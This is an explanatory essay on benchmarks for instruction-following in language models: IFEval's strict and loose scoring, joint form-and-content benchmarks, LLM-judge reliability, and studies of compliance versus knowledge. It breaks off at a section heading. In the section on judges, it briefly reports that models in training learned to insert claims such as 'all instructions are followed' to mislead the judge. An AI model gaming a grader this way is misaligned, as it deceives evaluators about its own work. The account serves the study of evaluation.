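Zhou and colleagues chose types of instruction that they thought were either easy to check or common in practice. Many people want an answer of a certain length or in a certain language. A request for an essay on Van Buren with no capital letters is probably included because it is easy to check.

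IFEval varies the wording of its constraints as well as their numbers and keywords. "Write 450 to 500 words" and "your response must contain 450 to 500 words" need the same checker with the same settings.

Some constraints are harder to check than others. A program can check a ban on commas by searching for one character. To count sentences, it has to detect where each one ends, and the period in an abbreviation such as "Dr." can look like the end of a sentence.

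### From random combinations to 541 prompts

The simplest way to make test prompts would be to take requests such as "write an essay" and add constraints at random. Zhou and colleagues rejected this because some constraints would clash, such as a requirement for five paragraphs and a limit of fewer than 20 words. Also, if every comma ban had the same wording, a good score might only show that a model had learned to obey that one phrase. They built the prompts in four steps instead:

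1. They generated basic requests and added one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of each.
2. They gave a language model a few solved examples and used it to find prompts that made no sense, which they removed.
3. They used the same technique to rephrase the remaining prompts, so that the wording varied.
4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand, one at a time.

Some of the 541 finished prompts combine constraints that are compatible but hard to meet together, even for a model that can easily meet each one alone. One prompt asks for a blog post with fewer than five sentences and at least 250 words, so even four sentences have to average at least 62.5 words each. Another asks for at least 60 sentences and fewer than 600 words, so the average sentence has to be shorter than ten words.

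### Strict and loose checking

Let *v*(*c*, *y*) again be the checker's verdict on constraint *c* and response *y*, written as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The strict rule takes the verdict on the response exactly as the model wrote it:

strict(*c*, *y*) = *v*(*c*, *y*)

This rule fails some responses that most people would accept. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and writes `P.S. **I do like the cake**`. The asterisks are markdown, a notation for formatting, and a chat window would normally show the words between them in bold, so the user would see the right sentence. But a simple checker compares characters, and the asterisks before "I" break the match, so the response fails.

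To catch such cases, Zhou and colleagues wrote three clean-ups:

- Remove common markdown symbols for emphasis, especially `*` and `**`.
- Remove the first line, in case it is an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:".
- Remove the last line, in case it is a sign-off such as "Hope it helps."

A program can apply none of these, any one, any two or all three, which gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 versions of the response. If *T*₁ to *T*₈ stand for the eight combinations, the loose rule is:

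loose(*c*, *y*) = 1 if *v*(*c*, *T*ₜ(*y*)) = 1 for at least one *t* from 1 to 8, and 0 otherwise

The email passes this rule because removing the asterisks leaves the exact phrase. One of the eight versions is the unchanged response, so any response that passes the strict rule also passes the loose one, and loose accuracy is never lower than strict accuracy.

The loose rule can also pass responses that should fail. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a response that breaks a word limit but passes once the program removes its first line. Suppose the limit is 150 words and the model writes 190 in two paragraphs. If the first paragraph has 60 words and no line breaks, the program counts it as the first line. Removing it leaves 130 words, so the response passes, although the user receives all 190.

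A less obvious weakness follows from the formula, which looks for a passing version separately for each constraint. One IFEval prompt is for a haiku about a lion that includes the words "forests" and "riddle" and has no commas. Here is an invented response:

> Gold among the trees
> forests hush as it walks by
> a riddle, a roar

The original haiku contains both keywords, so it meets the keyword constraint. Removing the last line removes the only comma, so the haiku also meets the comma ban and gets full marks under the loose rule. Yet no single version meets both constraints, because "riddle" and the comma are in the same line. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one, and cases like this are a good reason not to report the loose score alone.

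### Four accuracies

Many prompts have more than one constraint, so there are two ways to count successes. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts with every constraint met, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. Zhou and colleagues calculate each under the strict and the loose rule, for four scores in total.

A set of three prompts is enough to show the difference between the levels:

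| Prompt | Constraints | Met | Every constraint met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B | 2 | 1 | no |
| C | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 2 of 3 prompts |

Instruction-level accuracy is 5/6, or about 83%, and prompt-level accuracy is 2/3, or about 67%. The model broke only one constraint, but at the prompt level it gets no credit for meeting the other constraint in B.

Prompt-level accuracy also depends on how the failures are distributed across prompts. If the model had broken two of the six constraints, instruction-level accuracy would be 67%. Prompt-level accuracy would still be 67% if both failures were in C, but 33% if one was in B and the other in C.

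Even a fairly reliable model can do badly at the prompt level when prompts have several constraints. If it meets each constraint 90% of the time and the outcomes are independent, it meets two together 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and three together about 73%. Real outcomes needn't be independent, so the figure for three constraints could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

### Scores in 2023 and late 2026

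In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 S (small). The last row of this table is the mean of the four scores above it.

| Accuracy | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |
| Mean of the four | 81.28% | 51.22% |

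GPT-4 met every constraint in 416 of the 541 prompts under the strict rule and 429 under the loose one, so the clean-ups changed the result for 13 prompts. For PaLM 2 S, they changed the result for 21. Zhou and colleagues caution that the two models are not directly comparable because they differ greatly in size.

By late 2026, the best scores were close to the maximum. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which collects scores from developers' model cards (the descriptions they publish with a model), lists Sarvam-105B-1711 at 96.5% for prompt-level strict accuracy. At that rate, the model broke at least one constraint on about 19 of the 541 prompts. Some of these may be the kind of borderline cases that Zhou and colleagues warned about, so even a perfectly compliant model might not reach 100%.

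Very small models have come just as close. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports a score of 96.66 for LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as GPT-3. In the same comparison, the much larger Qwen3.5-9B scored 92.08.

A still smaller model, with 1.2 billion parameters, allows a fairer comparison with 2023. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct* reports its IFEval score as the average of the strict and loose accuracies at both levels. The model scored 86.23, about five points more than GPT-4's 81.28 on the same average.

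A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. With 541 prompts, a prompt-level score of 96.5% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.5 points either way. A one-point lead among the top models could easily be due to the choice of prompts.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 language-model benchmarks and found saturation in nearly half of them, especially the older ones. Expert curation affected how well a benchmark resisted saturation, but making the test data public did not. Zhou and colleagues released IFEval's prompts and code in 2023, and this finding gives reason to doubt that the release alone explains its high scores.

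Some evaluators now use other tests. The independent company Artificial Analysis lists the tests it runs in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which includes IFBench, a newer benchmark with constraints outside IFEval's 25 types, but not IFEval.

IFEval can still distinguish between weaker models. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* compares eight models on prompt-level strict accuracy, with scores from 72.6% to 94.5%. EKA-1, which has 26.3 billion parameters, scored lowest, about four points behind the 2023 version of GPT-4. Soket AI notes that most of the other models had been trained with reinforcement learning and EKA-1 had not.

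The spread among tiny models is even wider. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* reports scores of 52.37 for Llama 3.2 1B, 63.25 for Gemma 3 1B, and 86.23 for Liquid AI's own model of similar size. Post-training seems to affect these scores more than size does.

### How little knowledge a high score takes

LFM3-1.7B is much worse at recalling facts than at following constraints. It answered 7.07% of the public questions correctly in AA-Omniscience, a hard test of factual recall, the lowest score among the six models Liquid AI compared. Qwen3.5-9B answered 13.17% correctly. Liquid AI acknowledges that larger models still do better on knowledge, and it recommends against using LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct for tasks that depend on knowledge.

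The 7.07% probably understates LFM3-1.7B's knowledge. The model also scored 92.93 for avoiding false answers on the same test, so it evidently declined to answer many questions that another model would have guessed at. It scored 63.37% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25%. The safest reading is that a model needs very little obscure knowledge to do well on IFEval. These scores don't show that a model with no knowledge could do well.

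In one IFEval prompt, the model must summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A model trained on no text about Raymond could produce a made-up biography and still meet all three constraints.

IFEval requires some knowledge of language and notation, such as how to write Kannada and where the brackets go in JSON. But nearly all the prompts are in English, and the formats are standard ones that appear often in the training data of even small models. Developers may have trained their models specifically on IFEval's 25 constraint types, in which case the scores would overstate how well the models follow constraints in general.

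### Why published scores are hard to compare

Inspect Evals' *IFEval* is a maintained version of the benchmark in a UK government code repository. It installs a modified copy of Google's original code and sends each prompt to the model being tested. For the prompt about Raymond III, it runs separate checks for commas, highlighted sections and word count, and records whether the response passes each one. It then calculates the four accuracies and averages them into a "final accuracy".

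In the three-prompt example, final accuracy is 75%, halfway between 5/6 and 2/3, if the strict and loose verdicts agree. Inspect Evals also estimates the uncertainty in this score, which takes more care because all the constraints in a prompt apply to the same response, so their outcomes are often related. For example, a response that stops after one sentence may miss a word minimum, a postscript and a closing phrase. Treating these as three independent failures would make the score look more precise than it is.

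Inspect Evals deals with this by giving each constraint a value that includes its share of the prompt-level result:

value = ½ × (*a* + *b* × *m* / *n*)

In this formula, *a* is 1 if the model met the constraint, and *b* is 1 if it met every constraint in that prompt; each is otherwise 0. The prompt has *n* constraints, and the average prompt has *m*, which is 2 in the example. The single constraint in A gets 1.5, the two in B get 0.5 and 0, and the three in C get about 0.83 each. The six values add up to 4.5, so their average is again 75%. The software can then group the values by prompt when it calculates the standard error.

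Averaging is reasonable, but not everyone does it. Liquid AI used the average for LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct, while Soket AI uses prompt-level strict accuracy. LLM Reference labels some of its scores "loose" and doesn't specify a measure for many others.

The choice of accuracy measure can change a score a great deal. In 2023, PaLM 2 S scored between 43.07% and 59.11% on a single set of responses, depending on the measure. If one company had published the lower figure and another the higher one, readers might have thought the second had a much better model. The choice matters less when scores are high. If a model's prompt-level strict accuracy is 96.5%, its other accuracies can be at most 3.5 points higher.

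Developers also run the test differently. Sarvam's 96.5% is a mean over four samples, and its model reasoned before answering and could output up to 65,536 tokens (words or word fragments). Another developer on LLM Reference's list averaged five attempts. Companies can also report different scores for the same model. OpenBMB reports 86.7 for its own MiniCPM5-2B, while Liquid AI reports 87.83.

Settings can change a score by much more than one point. On the Hugging Face page for a Liquid AI model, a user of the model-sharing site described trying to reproduce published results on IFStruct, another instruction-following benchmark. Qwen3.5-4B scored 86%, 61.5% or 16%, depending only on its reasoning settings and how the software separated the reasoning from the final answer. The published score was 36.25%. IFEval could have the same problem, because if the software passes a model's reasoning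 to the checker along with its answer, a single comma in the reasoning would break a comma ban.

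## The joint view: meeting the constraints while answering the request

One of IFEval's prompts asks for a summary about Raymond III of Tripoli and sets three constraints. A model could meet all three while writing about gardening, but on the joint view it would not have followed the instruction. Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs, who built the LIFT benchmark, defined instruction-following in October 2026 as satisfying explicit constraints "while still performing the task for which the response is intended".

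The best argument for this definition is that a constraint describes the response to the request. A user who types a question and adds "Use at most three sentences" wants an answer of that length. Three sentences on an unrelated subject don't answer the question, so it's doubtful that they satisfy the constraint in the sense the user meant.

Many constraints are also much easier to meet if the model ignores the request. One task in *ComplexIF* requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. "Dogs bark. Bark peels. Peels rot." meets this constraint, but the model has to meet it while revising a poem about nature and love and obeying an earlier rule about quoted words. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". A score that ignores the poem doesn't reflect this added difficulty.

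The difference between the views fits in one formula. Let *a*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if response *y* carries out request *x*, and 0 otherwise. On the joint view:

follows(*q*, *y*) = *a*(*x*, *y*) × *v*(*c*₁, *y*) × … × *v*(*c*ₙ, *y*)

The narrow view drops the first factor. The joint view requires more knowledge when the scorer reads *a* more strictly. The response naming Thomas Edison as the builder of the ice rink passes if it only has to attempt the task, but fails if the answer has to be correct. Most benchmarks set a standard somewhere between these two.

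### Adding and dividing requirements

Two early benchmarks scored requirements about substance alongside those about form. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, sorted constraints into five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | Recommend Chinese films released before 1990 |
| Situation | Give advice on working from home to someone with a small child |
| Style | Explain how US states got their names in the style of Shakespeare |
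| Format | Answer in a table with the columns "Reason" and "Explanation" |
| Example | Continue the right pattern when some examples in the prompt follow another one |

The difficulty rises through five levels, usually by adding one constraint at a time. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for Chinese films released before 1990. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a model met every constraint at each level, and how many levels in a row it passed, starting from the first. A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 scores 2 on the second measure.

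A late-2023 version of GPT-4 was the best of the 13 models. It met every constraint in 84.7% of cases at level 1 and 61.9% at level 5, and it passed 3.3 consecutive levels on average. Some of these failures may have had little to do with following instructions, because the situation category includes mathematical word problems, where a mistake in arithmetic can count as a failure.

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, took finished instructions and divided them into yes/no questions. They produced 2,250 questions for 500 instructions and scored models by the share of questions with the answer yes:

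DRFR = Σ *r*ᵢⱼ / Σ *m*ᵢ

DRFR stands for decomposed requirements following ratio. Instruction *i* has *m*ᵢ questions, and *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer to its question *j* is yes and 0 if it is no.

Two of the instructions concern hotel reviews. One is to make a questionnaire that helps guests write reviews, and the response is scored on three yes-or-no questions. The other is to write ten one-sentence reviews, half of them positive, with a numbered label on each and a two-sentence summary at the end. That response is scored on eight questions. Suppose a model gets the questionnaire right, but one review runs to two sentences and the summary to three. Its score is the share of all the questions answered yes, which is (3 + 6) / (3 + 8) = 9/11, or about 82%. Averaging the scores for the two instructions would give 87.5%, and counting only instructions with every answer yes would give 50%.

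One of the eight questions is whether the text includes hotel reviews. The answer to any question is also no if the response contains nothing relevant to that question. Ten labelled one-sentence weather reports would therefore fail nearly all the questions, even though a program that counted labels and sentences would pass them.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and knowledge

The "hard" constraints that code can verify aren't necessarily more difficult than the "soft" ones that need a judge. *VerIF* (2025) compared the two methods and found that code was better at checking length, format and keywords, while an LLM was better at checking style and content. *Replay Failures as Successes* therefore uses both:

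*v*(*c*, *y*) = rule(*c*, *y*) if *c* is hard, and judge(*c*, *y*) if *c* is soft

Soft constraints on content make the score depend on knowledge again. Recommending films from before 1990 requires knowing roughly when they came out, and so does judging the recommendations. If the model replaces a film from 1985 with one from 1993, the response looks the same but breaks the constraint. The decoupling argument for the narrow view depended on this being impossible, because its checker had no information about the subject.

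Other content requirements need much less knowledge. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by how long they take. A human annotator marked both requirements as met, noting that the response included eight hikes and that they were in the right order. Neither note mentions whether the trails exist or the times are accurate, so a response with invented trails or times might also have passed. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess truthfulness.

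Even a benchmark built on the narrow view can include a constraint about facts. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* separates factual accuracy from compliance, which it defines as obeying rules about format, style or structure. Yet one of its 21 constraints requires all product names, features and figures to be accurate. This constraint is modular, since it could accompany any text about a product. Meeting it takes little knowledge here only because the prompt supplies the facts, such as a phone's two-day battery life.

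### Three recent benchmarks

The newest benchmarks combine form and content in different ways:

| | LIFT-Bench | AdvancedIF | *ComplexIF*, verifiable | *ComplexIF*, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 784 | 1,645 | 1,245 | 1,471 |
| Who or what checks | Programs and a judge | A judge | Programs | Mostly judges |
| Credit for partial success | Yes | No | No | No |
| Models compared | 17 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
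| Best score | 0.90 (Kimi K3) | 77.9% (GPT-5) | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

In LIFT-Bench, the model drafts a document on a topic such as the Ice Hockey World Championships. Most tasks include an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. The history section must describe the championships' origins, discuss their importance to the sport, be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. A judge decides whether the section meets the first two constraints, and programs check the others.

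The score has two parts:

score = 0.1 × *S* + 0.9 × *B*

*S* is the share of structural requirements met, such as having the right headings with text under them, and *B* is the share of all other constraints. Goldstein and colleagues say that a response with perfect formatting but no meaningful document scores close to zero. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because *B* includes constraints that programs check. If every section had the same mix of constraints as the history section, empty German prose that repeated "tournament" under the right headings would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. That is still a large penalty compared with IFEval, where the content of the prose doesn't affect the score.

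Goldstein and colleagues also included "flat" tasks, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on tasks with an outline but only 0.71 on flat ones, and no model scored above 0.85 on either set of flat tasks. All but one of the models still did significantly worse on flat tasks when the researchers looked only at tasks with ten constraints or fewer, so the number of constraints doesn't explain the drop. On the tasks with outlines, the frontier models met nearly all the content requirements, but their scores varied more on tables, lists, code and letter case.

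He and colleagues, mostly at Meta, had human experts write both the prompts for AdvancedIF and the rubrics, which are lists of yes/no criteria. Some prompts combine at least six instructions. Others come at the end of a conversation in which earlier instructions still apply, or follow a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each response, which passes only if it meets every criterion.

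GPT-5's score of 77.9% on AdvancedIF is better than it may look, because a model that met each of eight criteria 97% of the time would pass only about 78% of prompts if the outcomes were independent. He et al. also kept only prompts that had made a model fail, so ordinary requests should be easier. They avoided prompts that overlapped with other abilities, such as factuality. AdvancedIF tests whether a response does what the user asked, but it was not designed to test what the model knows.

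*ComplexIF*, from November 2026, has separate tasks for each kind of constraint. The verifiable tasks have one to three format constraints, spread over a conversation of four to ten user turns. Programs check whether the final response meets these constraints, but not whether it serves the request. The rubric tasks adapt prompts from AdvancedIF to new topics and have a median of six criteria. The benchmark includes a task only if a strong model met all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts.

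The models met 90.6% of individual rubric criteria but only 37.5% of the format constraints, so the "hard" constraints were harder to meet in this benchmark. The models ranked similarly on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.92, although a different model came first on each.

In one rubric task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to play Pixel, a social media strategist whose knowledge stopped in early 2023. The system prompt told Pixel to admit this limit if a user asked about later trends. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini gave confident advice about that month. A program could confirm that the response included the required emoji, but only a reader could tell that it broke the rule about admitting the knowledge limit.

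### How often judges are wrong

Defenders of the narrow view can reply that a joint score is only as reliable as its judge. *ComplexIF* tested this by giving identical responses to three judges. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The highest and lowest scores for a single model differed by 7.1 points on average and by as much as 8.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 were less than two points apart on the same tasks, so changing the judge could affect the score more than changing the model.

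The rankings hardly changed from judge to judge, with correlations of at least 0.97. Verdicts on single criteria were less consistent. Two judges agreed on about 93% to 95% of criteria, but they would have agreed on about 85% by chance, since most criteria pass. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64. The errors probably average out over thousands of criteria, but a verdict on one response is much less reliable.

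Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, so researchers also compare them with people. Jiang and colleagues reported that their judge agreed with human experts 88% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. A standard prompt for grading overall quality agreed with the experts only 67% of the time, which suggests that grading quality is a poor substitute for checking constraints. Qin and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 89% of their yes/no questions correctly. Using GPT-4 cost $19.40, compared with $1,416 for experts.

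The judge for LIFT-Bench did worse at catching failures. Human annotators checked each of 305 responses against a single constraint and found that 78 broke it. The judge passed 45 of those 78, but wrongly failed only six of the other 227. When it was given the full prompt and the whole document instead of the relevant part, it passed 68 of the 78. The sample wasn't random, so these aren't typical error rates, but they suggest that the judge is too lenient and that showing it less text helps.

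In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) concentrated on criteria, most of them from AdvancedIF, on which four judges disagreed. On the harder set, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 55.97%, where guessing would give 50%. AdvancedIF's own judge, o3-mini, scored 70.24%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.81%, but it had also helped to set the labels that counted as correct.

*SEQUOR* (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion, that models can judge compliance reliably, after testing four judges on responses known to satisfy or violate a constraint. The two results are compatible if most cases are easy. In a preliminary test by Pan and colleagues, four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) notes that few studies have tested whether a judge's verdict on a constraint stays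 the same when the evaluation prompt is reworded.

Judges can also be manipulated. He and colleagues found that models in training learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to their responses, which misled the judge. A program that counts words can't be misled this way. *ComplexIF* recommends using programs for format constraints and judges for everything else, and paying more attention to rankings than to absolute scores.

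### Ignorance or disobedience

The other objection is that a mixed score hides the reason for a failure, even with better judges. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* raises this objection to InFoBench, whose task-specific requirements make it hard to tell a model that can't follow instructions from one that can't do the task.

LIFT-Bench's formula has the same problem. Suppose two models get the structure right and are given equal numbers of format and content constraints. One meets every format constraint and half the content ones, while the other does the reverse. Both score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775, so the score doesn't show whether a model needs to improve its content or its formatting.

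The joint view's best answer is for a benchmark to publish three figures: the share of responses that meet every constraint, the share that carry out the request, and the share that do both. The last figure measures success on the joint view, and the other two help to explain it. All three have to come from the same responses. *ComplexIF* reports form and content separately but tests them on different tasks. LIFT-Bench tests them on the same documents, and Goldstein and colleagues publish scores for each type of constraint, but their headline figure combines them.

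Separate scores still don't explain every failure. If a model recommends a 1993 film to someone who wanted films from before 1990, the content score records an error but doesn't show whether the model had the wrong release date or failed to apply the limit. Giving the model the same question under different instructions, as Farajidizaji and Raina do, is one way to find out. For the film, a developer could simply ask the model for the release date. If the answer is 1993, the model had the right date and failed to apply the limit. If the answer is 1988, it applied the limit to the wrong date.

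## Whether compliance and knowledge vary separately across models

Publishing separate scores for compliance and correct answers adds almost nothing over publishing one of them if every model that knows more also complies better. If compliance is a separate ability, some models should comply well despite knowing little, and others the reverse. Training should also be able to improve either one without the other.

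LFM3-1.7B, a small model from Liquid AI, scores above 96 on IFEval but recalls few obscure facts. Some of the clearest examples of the opposite pattern are models trained to solve mathematics problems.

### Strong mathematics, weak compliance

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built the MathIF benchmark by adding constraints to 420 mathematics problems, ranging from primary-school word problems to questions from the AIME, a hard American competition. Each prompt has one, two or three constraints, in equal proportions. The 15 kinds of constraint resemble IFEval's. A program checks whether the response meets the constraints, and the researchers separately compare the final answer with the answer key. They also gave each model the same problems without constraints.

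Solving a math problem mostly requires working something out rather than knowing facts. MathIF therefore tests whether models that get answers right also obey constraints, and gives less evidence about factual knowledge.

None of the 23 reasoning models complied reliably. The most compliant, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.71% of prompts. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 65.48% of the unconstrained problems but met every constraint in just 15.47% of prompts. Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, solved only 40.95% of the problems but met every constraint in 27.86% of prompts. Each model is clearly better than the other on one measure, so a single scale of ability can't rank them correctly on both.

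But such pairs are exceptions. Across all 23 models, the published scores for compliance and for unconstrained mathematics have a correlation of about 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Three of the models include their working in the answer, which makes a comma ban much harder to obey, but excluding them lowers the correlation only to about 0.69. In Fu and colleagues' table, the models that were better at mathematics mostly complied better too, although they write that models that reason more effectively often struggle to comply.

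The difficulty of the problems may explain some of this correlation. Qwen3-32B met every constraint in 73% of prompts based on primary-school problems, but in only 18% of those based on the AIME. A model that is better at mathematics may therefore score higher on compliance without being better at following constraints in general.

Fu and colleagues also sorted four models' responses by whether they were correct and whether they complied with the constraints. They found fewer responses that were both correct and compliant than responses that were only correct or only compliant, and concluded that models often sacrifice one goal for the other. But low scores alone could produce this pattern. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, solved 32.14% of the problems with constraints in the prompt and complied 27.86% of the time. If correctness and compliance were independent, about 9% of its responses would be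 both correct and compliant, 23% only correct and 19% only compliant. The comparison with the unconstrained problems is better evidence of interference, because 21 of the 23 models solved fewer problems once constraints were added.

### Training that moves the two apart

Comparing a model with the version it came from is more informative than comparing unrelated models, because the size stays the same. Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the ordinary instruction-tuned models they came from. The IFEval scores are prompt-level strict accuracy.

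| Original model | Reasoning model | IFEval before | IFEval after | FollowBench before | FollowBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.38 | 78.74 | 61.82 | 49.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 80.96 | 58.04 | 60.12 | 51.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.03 | 57.11 | 59.14 | 46.70 |

The developers had trained all three reasoning models to imitate long written solutions. The drop for s1-32B amounts to about 124 of IFEval's 541 prompts. The training is unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of commas and capital letters, so it probably changed how the model responded to the constraints. These figures don't show how much each model improved at mathematics, or whether its factual knowledge changed.

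Fu and colleagues also trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were the most striking. Compliance here is the share of MathIF prompts in which the model met every constraint, and the mathematics score is an average over five other benchmarks.

| Training | Compliance | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 7.86 | 23.10 |
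| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small extra reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.52 | 24.80 |

After imitation and reinforcement learning, the model's mathematics score more than doubled and its compliance halved. One would expect this if the two abilities were at least partly separate. The evidence from the other three models is much weaker, because they complied with 10% of prompts or fewer to begin with and their compliance fell by at most about two points, which could be chance.

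The last row suggests that a model can improve at mathematics without necessarily losing compliance. The extra reward was for putting special markers around the reasoning, which is unrelated to MathIF's constraints. With this reward, the model kept most of its original compliance and scored 11 points higher at mathematics than before training.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss constraints partly because long reasoning puts thousands of words between the constraint and the final answer. To test this, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, so it could evidently meet many of the constraints it had missed. But the share of mathematics problems it solved fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's share fell much further, from 51.90% to 30.00%.

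They also varied the maximum response length for a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. Raising the limit from about 1,000 tokens to 8,000 increased the model's mathematics score from 28.73 to 39.82 and lowered its compliance from 19.05% to 14.29%. That drop is only 20 prompts out of 420, but it is in the direction they expected.

It is less clear whether newer reasoning models lose compliance in the same way. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models still overlook simple constraints, such as putting the answer in quotation marks, and struggle to balance competing ones. But the models it tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025. Sarvam's more recent model reasons before it answers and scores 96.5% on IFEval, so a reasoning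 model can also have high compliance. A high final score doesn't rule out that a model lost compliance earlier in training, because a developer can train it on mathematics first and repair its compliance afterwards.

Conversely, training a base model with rewards only for meeting constraints can make it compliant but leave it weak at mathematics.

### The same questions with reversed instructions

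Training on mathematics changes many things about a model at once. Farajidizaji and Raina changed only the instruction, keeping the models and questions the same. In multiple-choice tests, the normal instruction was to choose the correct option and the reversed one was to choose an incorrect option. In sentiment tests, the model had to label a text as positive or negative, or give the opposite of the correct label. For arithmetic problems, it had to return either the answer or twice the answer.

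They marked the responses to both instructions against the original answer key. Under the reversed instruction, a response that matches the key is therefore a failure. But a model may also miss the correct answer because it doesn't know it, which would look like obedience. To exclude these cases, they counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly under the normal instruction:

failure rate = P(*y*ʳ = *y* | *y*ⁿ = *y*)

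Here *y* is the correct answer, *y*ⁿ is the model's answer under the normal instruction and *y*ʳ is its answer under the reversed one. The vertical bar means "given that". On RACE-Middle, a set of 1,436 reading questions from English exams, the smallest model answered about 1,007 correctly. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chose the correct one for about 964 of these, a failure rate of about 96%.

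The models were five sizes of Qwen3.5, and each figure below is an average over three wordings of the instruction. Rotten Tomatoes contains snippets from film reviews, and MultiArith contains 180 arithmetic word problems.

| Parameters | RACE-Middle: correct under the normal instruction | RACE-Middle: failure rate | Rotten Tomatoes: failure rate | MultiArith: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.15% | 95.72% | 93.57% | 60.69% |
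| 2 billion | 81.11% | 97.97% | 84.14% | 21.51% |
| 4 billion | 90.62% | 80.74% | 36.83% | 19.91% |
| 9 billion | 92.76% | 25.09% | 49.92% | 5.19% |
| 27 billion | 95.01% | 4.15% | 8.63% | 17.73% |

The two smallest models could do the reading task but barely followed the instruction to do it wrongly. Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that solving a task and following an instruction are distinct abilities.

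Both abilities improve with model size, though. The largest model read best and had the lowest failure rate on RACE-Middle, and no model in the table read poorly but followed instructions well. The results are therefore also compatible with a single ability that improves reading scores first and responses to unusual instructions later.

Compliance improved unevenly with model size. On MultiArith, the failure rate rose from 5.19% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 17.73% for the largest one, even though the largest solved 97% of the problems under the normal instruction. The largest model gave the original answer instead of the doubled one for about 31 of the 175 problems it could solve. Wording also mattered a great deal for the mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage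 points across the three wordings.

The arithmetic figures need care. The smallest model solved only about 16 of the MultiArith problems, so its failure rate depends on very few cases. A low failure rate also doesn't prove that a model doubled the answer. If the answer is 12 and the model returns 19, the formula doesn't count a failure, because the model didn't repeat the original answer. Multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, because every option except the correct one obeys the reversed instruction. But a model that picked one of four options at random would have a failure rate of 25%, almost exactly the 9-billion-parameter model's rate on RACE-Middle.

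These instructions also differ from the constraints in IFEval. So do those in KCIF, a 2025 benchmark that adds answer-changing instructions to knowledge questions. Unlike "use at most three sentences", an instruction such as "return twice the answer" changes which response is correct. A model can't reliably double an answer it can't work out, so compliance here depends on the ability that the experiment is meant to separate from it. In the results, small models tend to do the usual task instead, but a model that does so may still be good at following word limits.

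Farajidizaji and Raina also tested only one family of models, with written reasoning turned off. A model that could write out its reasoning might more easily work out the right option and then pick another.

### What factor analysis finds

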